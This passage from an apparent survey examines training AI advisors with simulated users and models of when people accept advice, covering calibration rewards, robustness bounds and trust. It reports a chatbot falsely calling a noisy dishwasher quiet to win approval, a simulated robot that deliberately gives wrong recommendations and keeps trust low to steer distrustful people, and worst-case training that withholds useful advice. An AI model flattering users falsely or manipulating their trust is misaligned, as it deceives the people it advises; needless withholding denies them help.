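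In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) replace the listener who accepts or rejects an answer with a reader who makes a forecast. The language model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer. Suppose a patient has condition A with probability 60% and condition B otherwise. A paragraph that leads the reader to those probabilities scores −0.67 on average, while one that makes the reader 99% sure of A scores −1.85. Exaggeration lowers the average reward, as it does with log-loss.

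Band and colleagues would ideally train on the results of people's actual decisions, but they consider it too difficult to link what a reader learned to a later decision and its outcome. In tests that included human evaluation, the trained model was about as accurate as models tuned for factual accuracy and led to much better calibrated forecasts. The theory assumes that readers act rationally on their forecasts, so it doesn't cover someone who reads "60%" and treats it as certain.

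*RLHS* (2025) tries to restore the outcome to training by simulating it. Suppose a shopper wants a quiet dishwasher, and a chatbot falsely says that a noisy one is quiet. The shopper's feedback at the end of the conversation would be favourable, so training on it would reward the false claim. In *RLHS*, the shopper first decides whether to buy. A model then simulates what follows, such as whether the machine meets the shopper's needs, and a person or another language model gives feedback after seeing the result. This removes the incentive to please the shopper with a false claim only if the simulation shows that the claim was false.

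### Whether the gains hold with real people

A conversation needs a more elaborate simulated user, because each reply affects what the person writes next. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to play a user who has a goal but doesn't fully state it. To score a possible reply, they simulated the next few turns and rated the resulting conversation. The score rose with task success and with another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. It fell with the amount of text the user had to read and write, so this reward counts some of the user's effort.

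With simulated users, the trained model outperformed the best baselines by a relative 18.5% on average across three kinds of task. The starting point was low. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an AI's help. Those who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model.

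Some participants complained that the model asked for information they had already given. In a further test on a different set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The increase on clear questions may explain the complaints. A needless question adds only a little text to a conversation with a simulated user, but it may irritate a real person.

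In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with the same reward, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original, first on a benchmark built from real conversations and then when people compared two replies side by side.

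| Simulated user in training | Wins on the benchmark | Wins with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The study with people had 283 participants, who worked on the same kinds of document as in Wu and colleagues' study. Training with the role-playing user brought no detectable gain, while training with the more realistic simulator brought a clear but modest one. Participants chose the reply they preferred, so this gain doesn't show that the assistant would improve decisions that have a right answer. The two trained assistants did not differ significantly on the benchmark for mathematics and coding.

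Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing user, but their gains carried over to people. The two studies used different assistants, rewards and measures of success, and Wu and colleagues explicitly rewarded engagement and brevity. Suh and colleagues tested only their simplest role-playing user on people. Versions that began with a real person's message or took on a personality, such as impatience, did better on the benchmark, with win rates of 59.9% and 61.3% respectively.

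Using a more capable language model to role-play the user didn't significantly improve the assistant trained with it. By contrast, when Suh and colleagues used a larger model for the simulator trained on real messages, the assistant's win rate on the benchmark rose from 68.4% to 75.0%. They suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

Testing the assistant only with the simulator that trained it would have hidden the problem. With that role-playing simulator as the user, its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, close to the 88.7 of the assistant trained on the realistic simulator. With the realistic simulator as the user, the first assistant scored 72.9 and the second scored 82.5. A developer can run this kind of cross-check before paying for a study with people, if at least one simulator learned from real users.

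## What happens when the acceptance model is wrong

The cross-check that Suh and colleagues ran on their assistants works for any acceptance model. The developer trains the advisor under one assumption and measures team utility under another.

### Two ways to vary the assumptions

Many studies retrain the advisor for each assumption, as Bansal and colleagues did when they varied the user's accuracy and the mistake penalty. Likewise, in the main results of Wolczynski and colleagues, each point on TeamRules' curve represents a different advisor, trained for a particular expert and disagreement cost. These results show how much a developer can gain with a good model of the user, but not how much is lost when that model is wrong.

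A developer who retrains for each kind of user chooses the specialist Model S from the first section for people who accept advice only on hard cases, and the team is right 85% of the time. For people who accept advice only on easy cases, the developer chooses the generalist Model G, and the team is right 70% of the time. If the developer gives S to the second group by mistake, the team is right only 55% of the time, which is 15 points worse than with G or with no advisor.

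Only the second test measures robustness. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) uses it in a small simulation. The AI plans with one wrong input, and the researchers run its plan in the true model to measure how much of the best possible result it achieves. Tests with real people are rarer, but Vodrahalli and colleagues trained an altered confidence display on US data and found that it also helped people in the UK.

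### A bound on the loss

Suppose the developer's acceptance probability is wrong by at most ε in every case and for every candidate model. Decision losses lie between 0 and 1, and the error doesn't affect the cost of effort. For any one model, the difference between the estimated and the true team loss is the average of

**(estimated *p* − true *p*) × (loss(*m*, *y*) − loss(*h*, *y*))**

The first factor is never larger than ε and the second is never larger than 1, so the estimated team loss is within ε of the true one. The developer chooses the model with the lowest estimate. The true loss of this model is at most ε above its estimate, which is no higher than the estimate for the model that is really best. That estimate, in turn, is at most ε above the best model's true loss. Therefore

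**true loss of the chosen model ≤ true loss of the best model + 2ε**

(If rejecting advice also costs the person λ, the error affects effort too, and the limit becomes 2ε × (1 + λ).)

The loss can reach the full 2ε. Suppose a person is always wrong without advice and two AI advisors are always right. The developer expects the person to accept half of either advisor's recommendations, but the person accepts 40% from the first and 60% from the second. Because the developer expects both advisors to do equally well, they may pick the first, and the team is then right 40% of the time instead of 60%. Here ε is 0.1 and the loss is 0.2.

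An acceptance model can easily be wrong if its rates come from a different task. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports how people responded to advice in an art task for nonexperts and a professional dermatology task. In the art task, people whose own answer was wrong accepted right advice 31% of the time, and people whose own answer was right accepted wrong advice 33% of the time. In dermatology, the figures were 10% and 15%. A developer who used the art rates for the dermatology task would overestimate both by about 20 percentage points.

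With ε at 0.2, the bound on the loss is 40 points, but the real loss is usually much smaller. When the advice agrees with the person, the second factor in the formula is zero. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the AI contradicted people in 34% of cases. If both the chosen model and the best one contradict people that often, the loss is at most 2 × 0.2 × 0.34, or about 14 points.

The limit is even tighter if people would accept G's and S's advice equally often in the same case, because people's own errors then cancel out of the comparison. G and S differ in accuracy by 30 points on easy cases and 20 on hard ones, an average of 25. If people also accept right and wrong advice equally often within each group of cases, an error of ε shifts the comparison by at most 25ε points. The developer expects S to come out 10 points ahead, so S is still the better choice if ε is below 0.4.

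### Small errors near a threshold

The bound is useless if people follow a sharp threshold. Suppose the developer assumes that people accept when the AI displays a confidence of at least 0.75, but their true threshold is 0.80. At a displayed confidence of 0.78, the assumed acceptance probability is 1 and the true one is 0, so ε is 1. The bound then allows a loss of 2, which is more than anyone can lose on a decision.

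The average error may still be small, and the proof also works if the average over cases replaces the maximum. If only 4% of cases fall between 0.75 and 0.80 for both the chosen model and the best one, the chosen model is at most 8 points worse. But training can increase that share, because an advisor rewarded for crossing the assumed threshold may learn to display 0.76 in many cases. If it displays 0.76 for 30% of its recommendations, people whose real threshold is 0.80 will ignore all of those recommendations.

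The overall acceptance rate changes less abruptly when people have different thresholds. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 0.65 to 0.85 but the developer assumes a range of 0.60 to 0.80, the estimated rate is wrong by at most 25 percentage points.

### How many users must behave as expected

People might accept advice on easy cases instead of hard ones if they underrate themselves where they are good and overrate themselves where they are weak. S then loses to G by 15 points where the developer expected it to win by 10. If a share *s* of users accept only on hard cases and the rest accept only on easy ones, S's average lead in points is

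**10*s* − 15(1 − *s*)**

This is positive only if *s* is above 60%. The break-even share is different if the other users depart from the assumption in some other way:

| What the other users do | S's lead over G with them | S pays if this share behaves as assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept on easy cases only | −15 points | More than 60% |
| Accept everything | −5 points | More than 33% |
| Accept half of all advice at random | −2.5 points | More than 20% |
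| Accept nothing | 0 | Any share above zero |

If half of all users fit the assumption, S is the wrong choice in the first row and the right one in the others. So a developer who knows only how many users fit the assumption can't tell whether to use S.

Some users can also be worse off even when the average is positive. If 80% of users behave as assumed and 20% accept recommendations only on easy cases, S leads by 5 points overall, but the second group would make better decisions with no advisor.

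### Errors in how strongly confidence matters

Mahmood and colleagues tested what happens when the developer assumes the wrong thresholds for self-confidence. They trained college admissions advisors with weights for one pattern of thresholds, then simulated officers who followed another. The officers' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, so they were about 90% sure on privileged applicants and 60% sure on the others. The table gives the acceptance probabilities that follow from each of the five patterns:

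| Thresholds, between 0.5 and 1 | Acceptance when 60% sure | Acceptance when 90% sure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Mostly low | 64% | 4% | 16 |
| Mostly near the middle | 90% | 10% | 8.6 |
| Mostly very low or very high (U-shaped) | 70% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Always 0.75 | 100% | 0% | No limit |

The gain over the standard advisor was largest when the weights matched the true pattern. Wrong weights still gave a notable gain in most cases, but not when the true pattern was U-shaped. Judging by the ratios, there are two likely reasons for this exception. Acceptance depends least on confidence when thresholds are U-shaped, so an advisor gains least by specialising. Officers with these thresholds also accept 30% of the advice they get when they are 90% sure. An advisor trained for mostly low thresholds gave those cases almost no weight, so some of its extra mistakes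 there become final decisions.

In all five patterns, people accept less advice as they become more confident. The simulation shows that an advisor can tolerate a wrong estimate of how strong this effect is, but it doesn't cover people who accept more advice when they are confident, or whose confidence makes no difference.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested an already trained TeamRules advisor on the heart disease data by pairing it with simulated doctors and adding increasing amounts of random noise to their decisions to accept advice. The acceptance model had predicted the original doctor's responses well, with an AUC above 0.9. As the simulated doctors' responses departed further from the model's predictions, the advisor added less value. In some conditions with high disagreement costs, it left the doctors worse off than working alone.

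AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. A model that doubles every true acceptance probability has the same AUC as a model that gets them all right. With a disagreement cost α of 0.1, advice that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08 if people accept 90% of it. If they accept only 45%, it is worth −0.01, and the advisor should withhold it.

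Under the same withholding rule, underestimating acceptance can do more harm than overestimating it. If the developer expects 40% acceptance and the true rate is 20%, the advisor gives some advice that isn't worth the effort, but loses at most 0.05 on each piece. If the developer expects 20% and the true rate is 40%, the advisor withholds advice worth up to 0.10. In general, overestimation loses at most α on each piece of advice the rule allows, while underestimation can lose several times α. This comparison leaves out any effect of needless contradictions on later trust.

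### Opposite responses to distrust

If the acceptance rule has the wrong form, the best advice can reverse. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that searches 15 sites with a person. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which prevents injury but takes time. In the simulation, people who trust the robot usually follow its recommendation. Depending on the assumed rule, people who distrust it either use their own judgement or do the opposite of what it recommends.

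If distrustful people ignore the robot, it should recommend what it believes is right and try to gain their trust. If they do the opposite of what it recommends, it should recommend the wrong action so that they take the right one. It then also benefits from keeping their trust low, because people who reliably do the opposite are as easy to steer as people who reliably obey.

The table shows the average score when trust starts low, at 0.33, and the robot's sensors are accurate. Scores are negative because they count injuries and lost time. The third robot also expects people to do the opposite, but it earns an extra reward for raising trust, especially at the first few sites.

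| Robot | Distrustful people ignore it | Distrustful people do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expects people to ignore it | −711 | −878 |
| Expects people to do the opposite | −809 | −768 |
| Expects the opposite, with a reward for trust | −763 | −833 |

The wrong assumption lowers the score by 98 points if people ignore the robot and by 110 if they do the opposite of what it recommends, which is about 14% of the better score in each column. When trust started at 0.67, the same mistakes lowered the score by only 16 and 3 points, because both kinds of people then follow most of the robot's advice. For the same reason, a developer who has records only from trusting users can't easily tell which assumption is right.

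The robot that predicts opposition also worsens the effects of its mistake, because it lowered average trust from 0.33 to 0.22, and the two kinds of people differ most when trust is low. The robot that predicted people would ignore it raised their trust to 0.48.

These simulations had no human participants, so they don't show how often people do the opposite of what a robot recommends. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) instead assumes that people who distrust the robot rely on their own imperfect judgement. Under this assumption, the robot has no reason to manipulate their trust as long as it shares their values. But an honest robot would do badly with people who do the opposite of what it recommends (−878 in the table).

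### One policy for every level of rationality

A developer who can't find out how people respond might look for a policy that works reasonably well for everyone. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, studied when such a policy exists. In their model, an informed sender decides in advance what to reveal, and a receiver then chooses whether to act. The receiver makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake or when their rationality level is higher. If acting has a payoff 0.5 higher than not acting, a receiver at level 2 acts 73% of the time, and one at level 10 acts more than 99% of the time.

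Suppose the sender is a seller who only wants to make a sale. Two policies work equally well for the seller if the buyer is perfectly rational. Both give all the better products the same recommendation. For the other products, the first policy reveals exactly how good each one is, while the second labels them all "not recommended". A rational buyer refuses these products under either policy, but a buyer who makes mistakes responds differently.

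For example, suppose a buyer with a rationality level of 1 faces two equally common products, one that would leave the buyer worse off by 0.1 and one by 10. Under the first policy, the buyer buys the slightly bad product 48% of the time and the worse one almost never, so the overall purchase rate is 24%. Under the second, the buyer can't tell the products apart, expects to lose 5.05, and buys only 0.6% of the time.

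Feng and colleagues prove that the first policy always earns the seller at least half of what the best policy for the buyer's actual level of rationality would earn. The second policy has no such guarantee. A developer who tested both policies only on simulated rational buyers would see no difference between them.

If the sender's payoff also depends on the state of the world, no policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result for every level of rationality, even when there are only two possible states. With two states, Feng and colleagues recover a guarantee if the sender knows the rationality level to within some factor, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to that factor.

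The seller's guarantee doesn't cover an advisor trained for team utility, because that advisor has to lead people to the right decision and its payoff therefore depends on the facts. The impossibility proof doesn't directly apply either, because it concerns a sender who never prefers that the receiver refrain from acting. The proof also concerns the ratio between a policy's payoff and the best possible payoff, while the 2ε bound limits the difference between them. If the best policy has a payoff of 0.001 and another has a payoff of zero, the second achieves none of the best payoff but loses only 0.001.

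### When users change after deployment

An acceptance model can be accurate when people start using an advisor and become wrong later. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. Some received advice on every decision. The others received no advice on randomly chosen decisions and knew that the AI advised selectively. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

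People who considered themselves experts accepted the AI's advice less often over the series, even though the advice was always appropriate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues link this decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own judgement. Withholding some advice reduced the decline and increased acceptance in this group, but tended to lower acceptance among people with little confidence in their expertise.

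A selective advisor can therefore change how often people accept advice, which makes its developer's earlier estimate wrong. If that estimate came from a practice AI that advises on every case, it may be too low for people who consider themselves experts and too high for people who don't.

Specialising can change acceptance too. Under Amin and colleagues' rule, people become less willing to accept advice on other cases when an advisor contradicts them on cases where they feel sure. If the decisions are yes-or-no and errors are unrelated, S contradicts the person on 42% of easy cases and G on 18%. People then accept 58% of S's advice on hard cases and 82% of G's. The team is right 78.7% of the time with S and 74.1% with G, so S's lead shrinks from 10 points to less than 5.

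People can also adapt in helpful ways. In one experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, researchers lowered the AI's quality partway through a task. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered. Similarly, people who see how their decisions turned out may learn that S is good on hard cases and poor on easy ones, and so come to accept its advice on the hard ones.

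This kind of learning can mislead a developer who measures acceptance only with the current advisor. People who use G may reasonably accept everything, because it is as good as they are on easy cases and better on hard ones. G is the better advisor for people who accept everything, so the developer keeps it. But if people would have learned when to accept S's advice, switching to S could have raised the team's accuracy from 75% to 85%.

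### What each remedy costs

A developer who finds several acceptance models plausible can average over them. For separate decisions, the team loss is linear in the acceptance probability *p*, so if the advice itself doesn't affect acceptance, the developer can average the probabilities for each case and train once. This takes almost no extra computation, but the developer has to decide how probable each model is, and an unlikely model may turn out to be true. In the robot example, suppose there is an 80% chance that distrustful people ignore the robot. The robot whose model assumes they do has the best average score, −744, but it scores −878 if they do the opposite.

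Worst-case training instead chooses the robot that scores highest under its least favourable assumption about how people respond. Of the three robots, that is the one whose model predicts that people will do the opposite of what it recommends, with a worst score of −809. This cautious rule therefore selects a manipulative robot, which deliberately gives bad recommendations to people who distrust it.

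The developer could also choose the robot whose largest shortfall from the best score in any column of the table is smallest. This shortfall is 110 points for the first robot, 98 for the second and 65 for the third, so the rule selects the third, which has the reward for trust. The reward lowers the score by 65 points if people do the opposite of what the robot recommends, as its model predicts, and raises it by 46 if they ignore the robot.

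With a disagreement cost, worst-case training can teach an advisor never to contradict anyone. If people might reject everything, then in the worst case contradicting them incurs the cost and changes nothing. Even a narrower range of acceptance rates can make the advisor withhold useful advice. If acceptance lies between 20% and 60% and α is 0.1, the advisor plans for 20% and withholds any advice that is less than 75% likely to be right. If people would really have accepted 60%, some of that advice would have been worth almost 0.2 each time.

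With default weights such as 1 − *C*, the developer doesn't have to estimate thresholds. Mahmood and colleagues found these weights a reasonable choice for many of the patterns they tried. The weights assume evenly spread thresholds, a compromise between the other patterns. The resulting acceptance probabilities are wrong by at most 0.25 for the other three spread-out patterns and 0.5 for the fixed threshold. The developer loses some accuracy compared with the right weights and still has to measure people's confidence on the training cases. If people don't accept more readily when they are unsure, the weights can make the advisor worse than a standard one.

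Withholding advice removes much of the risk in the example of G and S. The last column below shows team accuracy if S advises only on hard cases:

| When people accept advice | G | S | S, silent on easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| On hard cases only | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| On easy cases only | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Always | 75% | 70% | 85% |
| Half the time, at random | 72.5% | 70% | 77.5% |

The selective version of S matches or beats both other advisors in every row, and the team never does worse than the person alone. If an advisor gives advice only where it is more accurate than the person, and people accept its right and wrong advice equally often, the acceptance rate affects how much the advice helps but can't make it harmful. This also requires that being contradicted takes no effort, because otherwise people spend effort even on advice they reject.

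The developer now needs to know which kinds of cases the person handles poorly. If the developer confuses the easy and hard cases, S gives advice only on the easy ones, and people who accept all of it are right 55% of the time. Even if the developer identifies the cases correctly, withholding advice on the easy ones leaves the person's errors there uncorrected. It can also raise or lower acceptance of the remaining advice, depending on how expert people feel.

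Wolczynski and colleagues suggest a further check before deployment. The expert tries the advisor on risk-free cases, and the developer drops the advisor if it lowers team utility. In their simulations, the check made no difference in most conditions but prevented the losses that occurred in some. The heart disease data include 87 patients for this check, which is a small sample for measuring the advisor's effect on a single doctor. Suppose advice improves 12% of decisions and spoils 8%, and contradictions carry no penalty. The true gain is 4 percentage points, but with 87 patients the standard error is almost 5. The check would reject this useful advisor about one time in five, and would pass an advisor that did 4 points of harm just as often.

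Re-estimating acceptance after deployment can reveal that the rule had the wrong form, but the error harms users while the developer collects data. To estimate an acceptance rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 96 cases in which the advisor contradicts the person. Estimating four separate rates, for right and wrong advice on easy and hard cases, requires at least 384. If the advisor contradicts people 34% of the time, collecting those 384 takes more than 1,100 cases, and the developer must also find out which recommendations were right. If the advisor withholds advice on easy cases, the developer can't learn from them how people would respond to it.

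Cursor's Tab model handles more than 1,100 requests in a second, but a doctor who judges 50 cases a day would take over four working weeks to judge that many. If the doctor's willingness to accept advice changes within that time, an estimate based on those cases averages the old and new behaviour.
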